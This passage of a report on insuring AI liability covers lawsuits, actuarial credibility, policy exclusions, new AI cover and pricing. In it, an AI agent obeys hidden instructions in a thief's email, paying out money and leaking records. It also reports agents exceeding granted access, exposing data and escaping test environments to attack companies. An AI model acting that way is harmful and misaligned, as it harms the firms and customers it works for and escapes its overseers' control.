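Similar cases against Google give some guidance on that probability. In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). The ruling lets the claim proceed but doesn't decide who is right. A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google said it would appeal (Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026)).

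In May 2025, a Florida court let a mother's wrongful-death suit against Character.AI's developer proceed after her son's suicide. At that early stage, the court rejected the argument that chatbot output is always protected speech. Character.AI and Google have since settled several suits over harm to users, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The companies have not published the amounts, so insurers can learn little from them about the size of losses. Companies also settle to avoid legal costs, publicity or an unfavourable precedent, even when they expect to win. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit filed in August 2025 after another suicide, seeks punitive damages, which could make an award much larger than compensation for the harm alone.

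Anthropic's settlement covers about half a million books, according to S&P Global, which works out at roughly $3,000 a book. A court gave it final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or $75 billion for half a million books, so the settlement is 2 per cent of the theoretical maximum. It resulted from how the company obtained pirated copies, not from its model's output to customers, and no test of the model would have predicted it. An underwriter pricing cover for an airline's chatbot should therefore leave it out.

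The two known payments differ too much for an average to be useful. Their mean is about $750 million, which is half the larger payment and more than a million times the smaller one.

### Which losses were insured

No insurer is publicly known to have paid for an AI failure in any of these cases. The Air Canada award would fall below almost any large company's deductible. In December 2025, analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI said they knew of no insurance cover for litigation involving generative AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or companies that use generative AI. They also saw no sign of insurance claims over harmful output from language models (Musselwhite (2025), in *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions*).

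Gallagher's 2026 survey may be consistent with this, even though one in five insurance professionals said their insured clients had already had losses linked to AI, as Rosanes reports. A client can have a loss without a claim if the loss is too small or the policy doesn't cover it. The survey also covers a broader range of losses. For example, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 when criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate its executives. A crime policy might cover that, but the loss would be evidence of how often thieves use AI, not how often Arup's own AI fails.

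The largest publicly reported losses may not be in any insurer's data, and public records may not include the claims insurers have paid. For example, Mosaic gave no figures for its claims experience with performance guarantees.

### How much weight a few claims deserve

Actuaries use credibility to decide how far to trust a small body of claims. In the classical version, they first calculate how many claims would be enough to rely on the data alone. If claims arrive independently and an insurer expects n of them, the actual number has a standard deviation of about √n, or 1 ÷ √n as a share of the expected number. About 90 per cent of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. For those outcomes to be within 5 per cent of the expected number,

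1.645 ÷ √n = 0.05, so n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

An insurer with n claims, where n is less than 1,082, gives them a weight of Z = √(n ÷ 1,082) and gives the remaining weight to a prior estimate. With 30 claims, Z is about 17 per cent.

In the example of 1,000 firms with chatbots, the insurer expected 20 claims a year at $200,000 each. Suppose it gets 30. The observed claim rate is 3 per cent, but the new estimate is

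0.17 × 3 per cent + 0.83 × 2 per cent ≈ 2.17 per cent.

The expected loss per firm rises from $4,000 to about $4,330, instead of the $6,000 that the year's claims alone would give. If the prior estimate was badly wrong, the price will be too, for years.

Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re asked in The Royal Gazette whether underwriters should use lawsuits to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are, or stress-test customers' AI systems. Credibility weighting lets underwriters combine the two, with a test result as the prior estimate. With 30 claims, the test result still receives five-sixths of the weight in the combined estimate.

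The 1,082 standard also applies only to the number of claims. When claim sizes vary, the insurer needs 1,082 × (1 + CV²) claims, where CV is the standard deviation of claim size divided by its mean. If CV is 3, which is plausible when most claims are small and a few are huge, the requirement rises to 10,820 claims, and the weight given to 30 claims falls to about 5 per cent.

### When claims go out of date

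At 20 claims a year, the insurer would need 54 years to collect 1,082 claims. An insurer with 20,000 such customers would still need almost three years, and by then most of those customers would have replaced their models.

Liability claims also arrive slowly. The Air Canada passenger used the chatbot in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal decided the case in February 2024. The best-known chatbot claim therefore concerns a product that predates the current generation. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers can't use their usual approach of offering limited cover and expanding it as claims accumulate, because models based on past claims will always lag behind the technology. They also expect private claims data to lose its commercial value quickly.

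By a rough calculation, ten years at 20 claims a year would give the insurer 200 claims and a weight of 43 per cent if old claims stayed relevant. If the insurer instead counts claims half as much with each year that passes, because the technology has changed, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 40 claims (20 + 10 + 5 and so on), and the weight stays below 20 per cent however long the insurer waits.

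The insurer also does not know whether old claims overstate or understate current risk. If incidents per unit of use did fall by 80 per cent in two years, an insurer using 2023 frequencies in 2025 would overestimate frequency fivefold. If customers meanwhile let agents move money, which earlier chatbots could not do, the old claims would understate severity.

### Borrowing claims from human error

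Claims against people are plentiful and change more slowly than claims involving AI. Insurers can use them to estimate severity when setting a premium, as Trout and colleagues suggest, but they are a poor guide to frequency. For example, lawyers seldom invent court rulings, so malpractice records wouldn't show how often invented rulings appear when lawyers use chatbots.

Even the severity of a loss depends on who pays. Risk & Insurance reports that courts and regulators generally hold the company using an AI system responsible for its output, and that AI vendors' standard contracts cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees. If a hospital pays a vendor $100,000 a year and owes a patient $1 million for a missed diagnosis, it can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor under such a contract. Malpractice payments might then estimate the hospital's loss well but overstate the vendor's tenfold,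 unless the patient sues the vendor directly.

Cyber insurance claims may be an even weaker substitute. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, classified 357 public AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She judged that no standard cyber control, such as software patches or stronger logins, would have helped in 329 of them, or 92 per cent (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She made these judgements alone and from public reports, but the result makes sense because a stronger login doesn't stop an authorised chatbot from giving a wrong answer. Insurers therefore can't learn much about most of these incidents from knowing which controls reduce cyber claims. Kenneally also found that harmful outputs were a small share of all incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones.

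Past claims can help insurers reduce losses even when there are too few claims to price the risk. The Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims against US anaesthetists to find out what had gone wrong, and Trout and colleagues credit the resulting safety practices with helping to cut deaths sharply. AI insurers could study their first few dozen claims in the same way.

Some AI losses have no close human equivalent. The nearest match for a suit over a chatbot user's suicide may be a malpractice claim against a therapist. Insurers could use such claims to estimate the size of an award, but not how many awards one faulty version of a chatbot could produce, because a therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients at a time and a single version of a chatbot may talk to millions of people.

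## What policy wordings and filings show about silent AI exposure

Silent AI exposure means the AI losses that insurers may owe under policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues describe it as "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. How much insurers would pay depends on policy wording that they mostly wrote before companies used AI agents.

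### One incident, five policies

Suppose a travel company's AI agent answers customers, changes bookings and pays refunds. A thief emails it hidden instructions, and the agent pays him $300,000 and sends him 50,000 customer records. The agent also cancels 200 holidays by mistake and falsely tells customers that a hotel has closed because of food poisoning. Shareholders then sue the directors, who had said that staff checked every refund.

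| Policy | Claim | Why the insurer might pay | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | The hotel sues for defamation | The policy covers defamation | The policy has an AI exclusion |
| Professional liability | Customers want compensation for cancelled holidays | The policy covers negligent service | The policy excludes errors in AI output |
| Cyber | Customers sue over the leaked records | The policy covers data breaches | The agent had permission to read the records |
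| Crime | The company wants its $300,000 back | The policy covers theft by deception | The thief deceived software, not an employee |
| Directors' and officers' | Shareholders sue over the false statement | The policy covers claims of misleading investors | The directors knew the statement was false |

The cyber claim could depend on whether hidden instructions in an email count as "unauthorized access" to a computer system, which Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat as an open question in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They also consider coverage under crime policies unclear, because some policies require a "direct" communication from the thief and insurers may dispute whether AI-generated content qualifies.

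General liability would probably not pay for the cancelled holidays, because it covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation, not ordinary financial loss. According to Gallagher Re, product liability may cover physical harm from AI, but not discrimination or financial loss.

The law firm Fenwick argues in *The End of 'Silent AI'* that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not on the technology behind it. If the hotel sues for defamation, the general liability insurer may have to pay. If it sues the company for running its software negligently, that insurer can say the claim belongs under professional liability. The hotel's lawyers may therefore decide which insurer pays without having seen either policy. Each insurer also narrows its own policy without checking what the others have removed, so some claims may not be covered by any policy.

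In a September 2026 report, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. They said each involves different policies but, as *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out, didn't name them. The two firms also warned that ordinary computer logs may not show what happened. If the travel company kept no record of the agent's instructions and actions, it might be unable to prove that a thief, rather than a software error, caused the $300,000 payment.

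### The comparison with silent cyber

Insurers have had a similar problem with cyber risk. *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) reports that about twenty years ago, insurers realised their ordinary property and liability policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced. They responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies. The problem became more urgent after the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world in 2017. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurers, then required property insurers to state by 2020 whether their policies covered cyber losses, according to Leung and colleagues.

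AI is harder than a cyber event to separate from other causes of loss. With silent cyber, the usual question is whether a cyber event caused another kind of loss, such as a factory shutdown. The parties to an AI claim may have to decide whether the software caused the loss, was a misused tool, was itself the defective product, or was simply in use at the time. AI is also spread more widely through a business. Fenwick notes that a retailer can take on AI risk when its staff use a public chatbot to summarise contracts or screen job applicants, even if it has never bought an AI product.

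Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several kinds of silent liability policy already cover AI liability, that fears about insurability are exaggerated or unwarranted, and that express AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may be right about the direction of the market, but an insurer can owe a loss under an old policy without having collected enough premium to pay it.

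### The three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that US insurers can use in their policies. Since January 2026, it has offered three endorsements (policy amendments) that exclude generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them as follows.

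| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would exclude the hotel's claim. If the agent tells a customer with a nut allergy that a meal is safe and the customer falls ill, CG 40 47 excludes that claim, but CG 40 48 leaves it covered. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover injuries from work a company has finished or goods it has sold, such as a toy with a built-in chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice.

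All three forms are optional, and an insurer can use one for some clients and not others. None of them amends the travel company's professional, cyber, crime or directors' policies, so they would not affect four of the five claims in the example.

The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning model that can "create content or responses" after training on data. This clearly includes chatbots and image generators. It is less clear whether it includes the camera system in Lyons's example of a factory, where the system passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices. The system writes nothing, but an insurer could argue that a "pass" result is a response.

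Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, defends them by arguing that an underwriter who can't exclude an unfamiliar risk may refuse the client altogether (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). A general liability policy without AI cover would still protect the travel company if a customer slipped in one of its shops.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion

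The US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers' policies, professional liability, and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage employee benefit plans. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, the exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include the factory camera, and probably a spam filter or a credit-scoring model.

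The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity", so it can apply even if the policyholder never used AI. If an outside bookkeeper used an AI tool to prepare the travel company's accounts, and shareholders sued the directors because the accounts were false, the insurer could try to invoke the exclusion. The exclusion also removes coverage for claims over failing to notice AI-generated content from a third party and over the company's own AI policies and procedures.

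The research institute RAND studied Berkley's exclusion for a September 2026 report on insurers' filings. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, gives two examples of securities suits that the exclusion removes from cover, one against an executive who exaggerated the company's AI and one against an executive who disclosed too little about it. Directors' policies often already exclude deliberate falsehoods, as Leung and colleagues point out, but Berkley's wording would also exclude claims over honest mistakes.

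Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that Berkley's wording excludes 39 of the threats and the ISO forms only three. The gap is partly due to their method, since for the ISO forms they counted only threats that the published wording directly captures. They expect these forms to exclude considerably more if courts read them broadly.

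### Filing, approval and use

US states regulate insurance, and many insurers must file new policy wording with a state regulator before using it. An exclusion affects a client only if the insurer then adds it to that client's policy, and affects a claim only if the insurer invokes it. The available figures mostly describe exclusions that insurers have filed or added to policies, rather than those they have invoked.

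More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought approval to exclude AI from general liability policies, as PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports. AIG and Great American have also asked regulators to let them limit AI liability, according to S&P Global.

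In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of these requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes the approvals as a sign that exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals.

The 80 per cent is the share of requests that regulators approved, not of insurers or policies. If an insurance group's ten subsidiaries each file the same exclusion in 50 states, they make 500 requests. If regulators approve 400, the approval rate is 80 per cent, even if the group never adds the exclusion to a policy.

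There is much less evidence on how many insurers use the AI exclusions. RAND found ISO forms in more than 80 per cent of US property and casualty policies but had no data on adoption of the exclusions. Lam didn't know either when Insurance Journal asked him in July. John Farley, a broker at Gallagher, said that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt them (Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*). Before the exclusions took effect, George Lewin-Smith of Testudo had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo sells cover for the losses they exclude, so it would benefit from wide adoption.

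Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most kinds of policy, but she told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive. A company that uses AI throughout its business could move to a competitor.

Some changes also don't appear in the filings. Surplus lines insurers, which take risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline, generally don't need approval for their wording, and Independent Agent reports that some already exclude AI. Other insurers narrow cover without a separate exclusion, by changing a definition or the questions on an application form. Fenwick warns that policyholders may discover the change only when they make a claim.

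RAND found that most insurers neither include nor exclude AI in their policies, although it identified this group by elimination. Research by the broker Willis, reported by Rosanes, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either expressly covering it or absolutely excluding it. Both findings could be true, because the same insurer can exclude AI from one kind of policy and leave it unmentioned in another.

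### The dispute over "arising out of"

The ISO and Berkley exclusions both apply to losses "arising out of" AI. Suppose the travel company publishes a false claim about the hotel in one of three ways:

- Its agent invents the claim and emails it to customers.
- An employee asks a chatbot to summarise reviews of the hotel, then rewrites the summary and adds the claim by mistake.
- An employee makes up the claim and uses a chatbot only to correct the spelling.

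The exclusion would almost certainly apply to the first case. If an insurer had to show only some connection between AI and the loss, it might argue that the exclusion applies to all three. If AI had to be the real cause of the loss, the exclusion would apply only to the first case and perhaps the second.

Policyholders have a good argument for the narrow reading. Jones Day, a law firm writing for policyholders, says that exclusions must be clear and that the usual rules of interpretation favour cover if they aren't. It advises clients to negotiate the phrase out of the policy or add an exception for incidental use of AI. But McMullin said in July 2026 that there was no leading court case on the new exclusions. She expects the first disputes to arise under professional and directors' policies.

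In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said that much AI risk develops from existing risks, and that it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of a loss (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh arranges insurance for companies, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad. But the spelling example supports its argument, because once staff use AI for most documents, a broad reading could exclude almost any claim involving a document.

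### When an agent causes a loss without an attacker

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to an August 2026 Reuters report (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026). Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee stealing data, but an AI agent can cause the same damage with access that its owner gave it.

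In the report's example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of the weaknesses, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and there may be no unauthorised access at the outset. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. Those incidents caused no reported damage.

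MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policies. QBE says that its cyber policies still cover the losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. This would help the travel company if the thief's email led to the data leak. It would help less if the agent had sent the records to the wrong person by mistake, because without an attacker the parties could disagree about whether the leak was a conventional cyber incident. In September 2026, Beazley introduced a "clarifying endorsement" on how its cyber policy treats AI-related attacks (Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026)).

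Some executives told Reuters that insurers were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The second exclusion might apply to an agent that bought 10,000 hotel rooms because it predicted that prices would rise.

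### Estimating the silent exposure

Counting policy wordings doesn't show how much money is at stake. Leung and colleagues found a public position for 461 of their 1,430 combinations of threat and product. Of those 461, 53 per cent were express cover, 28 per cent were silent and 20 per cent were exclusions. Their list contains 14 AI products and only six older kinds of policy, and each counts equally however many companies hold it, so the 28 per cent doesn't necessarily contradict Trout and colleagues' estimate that over 90 per cent of exposure to agents is silent. Leung and colleagues also relied on marketing material, which may describe broader cover than the contracts provide.

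An insurer can make its own estimate for one kind of policy by multiplying five numbers:

expected silent loss = policies × share of clients using AI × yearly chance of an AI loss × chance that the policy covers it × average payment.

In an invented example, an insurer has 10,000 policies and 60 per cent of its clients use AI. If each of those clients has a 1 per cent chance of an AI loss in a year, and the policy has a 40 per cent chance of covering it, the insurer should expect 60 losses a year and pay for 24 of them. At $250,000 each, those 24 would cost it $6 million a year, or $600 per policy.

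The average payment has to reflect the policy limit. If five of six losses cost $100,000 each and the sixth costs $5 million, the average loss is about $917,000. With a $1 million limit and no deductible, the average payment is $250,000.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Expected silent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
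| Policies in force | 10,000 | Known | $6 million |
| Share of clients using AI | 60% | 23% to 88% | $2.3 million to $8.8 million |
| Yearly chance of an AI loss | 1% | 0.1% to 3% | $0.6 million to $18 million |
| Chance that the policy covers it | 40% | 15% to 75% | $2.3 million to $11.3 million |
| Average payment | $250,000 | $100,000 to $600,000 | $2.4 million to $14.4 million |

The range for AI use comes from a 2026 McKinsey survey that Hinton cites. The survey found that 88 per cent of organisations use AI in at least one part of the business, but only 23 per cent are scaling up AI agents. The other ranges are invented. The expected loss would be about $35,000 with every uncertain input at its lowest value and about $119 million with every one at its highest.

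The chance of a loss matters most here because its range is the widest, and it is also the hardest input to narrow. The insurer can ask clients how they use AI and pay lawyers to read the policies, but it has few claims from which to estimate how often AI causes a loss. The inputs also depend on each other. If "using AI" includes summarising documents, more clients count as users, but their average chance of a loss is lower.

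When the wording is uncertain, the insurer can expect to pay about 24 of the 60 claims if each depends on its own facts. But if one court ruling settles what the same words mean in every policy, the insurer will pay either all 60, at a cost of $15 million, or none. The expected loss is $6 million either way, but the insurer can't reduce its uncertainty about the ruling by selling more policies with the same wording.

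Disputes cost money even when the insurer wins. If lawyers' fees came to $50,000 for each of the 60 losses, they would add $3 million to the estimate.

Exclusions would lower the insurer's estimate without making AI safer. Suppose the insurer adds an AI exclusion to half its policies, which cuts the chance that those policies cover an AI loss from 40 to 5 per cent. Its expected payments fall from $6 million to about $3.4 million. Its clients still suffer 60 losses, and they or the people they harmed bear more of the cost.

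### How much insurers know about their clients' AI

An underwriter who believes a client manages AI well may see little reason to charge for silent cover. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half of respondents reportedly thought clients managed AI risk adequately. But according to Hinton, Deloitte found that only one organisation in five has a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

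The Lloyd's respondents could still be right despite these figures. Their survey collected opinions about other companies and its result is a share of respondents, whereas Deloitte's figure is a share of organisations. The Lloyd's question was also about AI risk in general, while Deloitte's figure concerns agents. In the McKinsey survey, 38 per cent of organisations were neither scaling up agents nor experimenting with them. A company that uses AI only to draft emails may have no governance for agents and still manage its AI risk adequately.

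An insurer could run a better test by having its underwriters rate a random sample of its policyholders and then having someone inspect those policyholders' controls. It would learn whether its underwriters can recognise weak controls, though not yet whether weak controls lead to more claims.

### What an exclusion reveals about risk

AI exclusions suggest which claims insurers fear. ISO's exclusions apply to injury, damage and defamation caused by generative AI, while Berkley's also applies to what a company tells its investors about AI. Neither closely matches the lawsuits so far. RAND found that 150 of 249 generative AI suits concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models, and most businesses don't train models. Insurers therefore seem to be preparing for claims that have rarely reached court.

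An exclusion doesn't show how likely or expensive the excluded claims are. An underwriter who is confident that a client's chatbot will lead to $4,000 a year in claims can charge for it, but one who thinks the figure could be anywhere from $40 to $40,000 may exclude it, even if the true figure is $400. Insurers may also exclude a risk because it could cause losses for many clients at once, or because they want to sell the cover separately, as Jones Day says they are trying to do. A policy that doesn't mention AI isn't good evidence of low risk either, since the insurer may never have asked its clients about AI.

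## What policies on sale, their limits and their prices reveal

New policies, mostly from small specialist sellers, now cover some of the claims that insurers have begun to exclude from ordinary ones. Three of these sellers, Armilla, Testudo and AIUC, are coverholders, as the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve explains in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Coverholders are agencies that choose clients, set terms and collect premiums on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's market, and the insurers pay the claims.

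### The cover on sale

Armilla launched its standalone AI liability policy in April 2025, according to FF News. Armilla's product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, lists third-party claims over wrong answers, defamation, leaked secrets, agents' mistakes and damaged property, as well as regulators' investigations and fines. It doesn't mention bodily injury, copyright or money stolen from the policyholder. In the earlier example of the travel company, the policy might pay the customers whose holidays the agent cancelled and the hotel it defamed, but probably wouldn't replace the $300,000 the thief took.

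In one of Armilla's illustrations, the policy sets an accuracy target for an agent that places orders. The agent falls below the target, clients claim their extra costs, and the insurers pay. This combines the threshold of a performance guarantee with a liability claim. Armilla doesn't explain what happens if the agent stays above its target but one of its few errors is very expensive. The product page lists no exclusions, and according to the page, cover depends on the wording of each policy.

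Testudo's cover is for companies that use generative AI. Atrium, one of the insurers behind it, says it pays legal costs and damages when a third party sues over AI-generated output and general liability insurance may not apply. The limit rose to $9.25 million per client when Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing the cover (FinTech Global, *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*).

AIUC sells insurance alongside its AIUC-1 audits. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) gives the examples of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Beazley provides the insurance, according to Proeve, and the first publicly named customer is the AI voice company ElevenLabs.

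HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It lists bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which closely matches what the broadest ISO exclusion removes from general liability policies. The cover probably wouldn't pay for money a customer lost by following a chatbot's bad advice. HSB sells it through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies once regulators approve, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

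Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million in funding (Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026)). According to Hinton, it plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If that money is the $10 million it raised, two losses of $5 million would use it up.

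| Seller | Who carries the risk | Who can buy | What triggers payment | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Lloyd's underwriters; backers are Chaucer, AXIS and Convex | Developers and users of AI | Third-party claims and regulatory investigations | $25 million per client, $5 million per model |
| Testudo | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | Companies using generative AI | Third-party claims over AI output | $9.25 million per client |
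| AIUC | Beazley | Vendors of AI agents and their customers | Harm caused by an agent | Not given at launch |
| HSB | HSB and partner insurers | Small and medium-sized businesses | Claims for injury, damage, defamation and similar wrongs | Not given at launch |
| Harbor | Harbor, at least in part | Companies running AI agents | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |

Under Armilla's two limits, a client with one chatbot has at most $5 million of cover and would need five insured models to reach the full $25 million.

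Many companies will instead get AI cover through a policy they already buy. *AI Risk Is Here* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that Westfield Specialty adds wording to some policies to cover AI tools used in hiring and other employment decisions. Jeff Kulikowski of Westfield also treats AI errors as professional service errors when a technology company provides the service for a fee, so a hallucination can fall under the same wording as a software bug. Proeve lists Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox as insurers whose technology policies can include an AI endorsement. Corgi offers one for directors', professional and cyber policies.

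In a policy that covers AI, a broad definition of the term helps the policyholder. Munich Re and HSB define AI as "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action". This would include the factory camera that W. R. Berkley's equally broad definition excludes.

### How much insurers have sold

There are no reliable public figures for the number of AI liability policies sold or the premiums paid. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated policies "immaterial". The premium for AI endorsements is even harder to measure, because the client pays one price for the whole policy. If a $50,000 technology policy gains an AI endorsement at no extra charge, the AI premium could be anything from zero to a large share of the $50,000.

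Surveys suggest more demand than sales do. More than 90 per cent of the 600 business representatives surveyed by the Geneva Association (2026) saw a need for generative AI cover, and two-thirds said they were willing to pay more for it. But a company that wants cover may still reject the price or the exclusions when offered a policy.

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts premiums for all US property and casualty insurance at about $900 billion a year. For Kvist to be right, a market more than half that size would have to grow from almost nothing in five years. Kvist is raising money to build that market, and his forecast provides little evidence about current risk.

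### How the largest developers pay for losses

*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025) reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, but everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

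OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a summary of the same Financial Times report. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a head of insurance to run a programme that includes "emerging AI-related exposures" and to lead its evaluation of captives.

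A captive can give a developer access to reinsurance and a disciplined way to save for losses. But the developer pays the premium to a company it owns, and if the premium is too low, the developer bears more of the eventual loss itself. The premium is therefore an outside estimate of risk only if reinsurers take a large share on terms they set.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In its filing, the company warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks an incident is.

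The filing also shows that insurance didn't cover the full cost of the copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers may have paid part of it or nothing. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties without limit. In effect, Anthropic is providing insurance itself, and outsiders can't separate the price of that insurance from the rest of the contract.

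Anthropic can afford large losses, since it has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Trout, who works for AIUC, estimates that a company can get at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers. He also expects developers' existing policies to exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and to cap the payment for any single error well below the policy's total limit. Market prices for developers' insurance, if anyone published them, would therefore mostly reflect smaller, more ordinary claims.

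### Two insurers, one price

The loading in the first chatbot example combined several charges. Separating them gives

premium = expected loss + capital charge + uncertainty charge + expenses + profit.

The capital charge applies even if the insurer knows the odds exactly, while the uncertainty charge covers the chance that it is wrong about them. An insurer of a new AI agent needs both charges, whereas a casino knows the odds of a roulette wheel and only has to hold capital against losses.

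Suppose two insurers each quote $100,000 a year for the same policy, with a $5 million limit:

| Part of the premium | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Capital charge | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Uncertainty charge | $25,000 | $2,000 |
| Expenses | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Profit | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Premium | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Insurer A is small and holds $200,000 of capital for this policy, which costs it 10 per cent a year. It hasn't tested the agent and thinks the expected loss could be as high as $75,000, so it charges for half of the $50,000 gap. Insurer B has many unrelated policies and needs only $80,000 of capital for this one. It has tested the agent thoroughly, and its pessimistic estimate is $64,000.

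If claims cost $500,000 on average, A expects the agent to cause one every 20 years and B expects one about every eight, yet their quotes are identical. Better testing could also leave a price unchanged if it raised the expected loss and lowered the uncertainty charge by the same amount.

If neither insurer is selling at a loss, the $100,000 price puts a ceiling on how likely each thinks a full $5 million payout is. A 2 per cent annual chance of that payout would cost $100,000 on average, so both must think the chance is lower. Expected losses alone would lower the ceiling to 0.5 per cent for A and 1.2 per cent for B, but an outsider can't see those figures.

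### Competition and crude pricing

Suppose a rival offers the same policy for $80,000. A can match the price and still have $13,000 left after expected loss, capital and expenses. B would fall $12,000 short of its costs, so it either leaves or sells at a loss to keep the client. If B leaves, insurers with lower estimates set the market price, whether or not those estimates are right.

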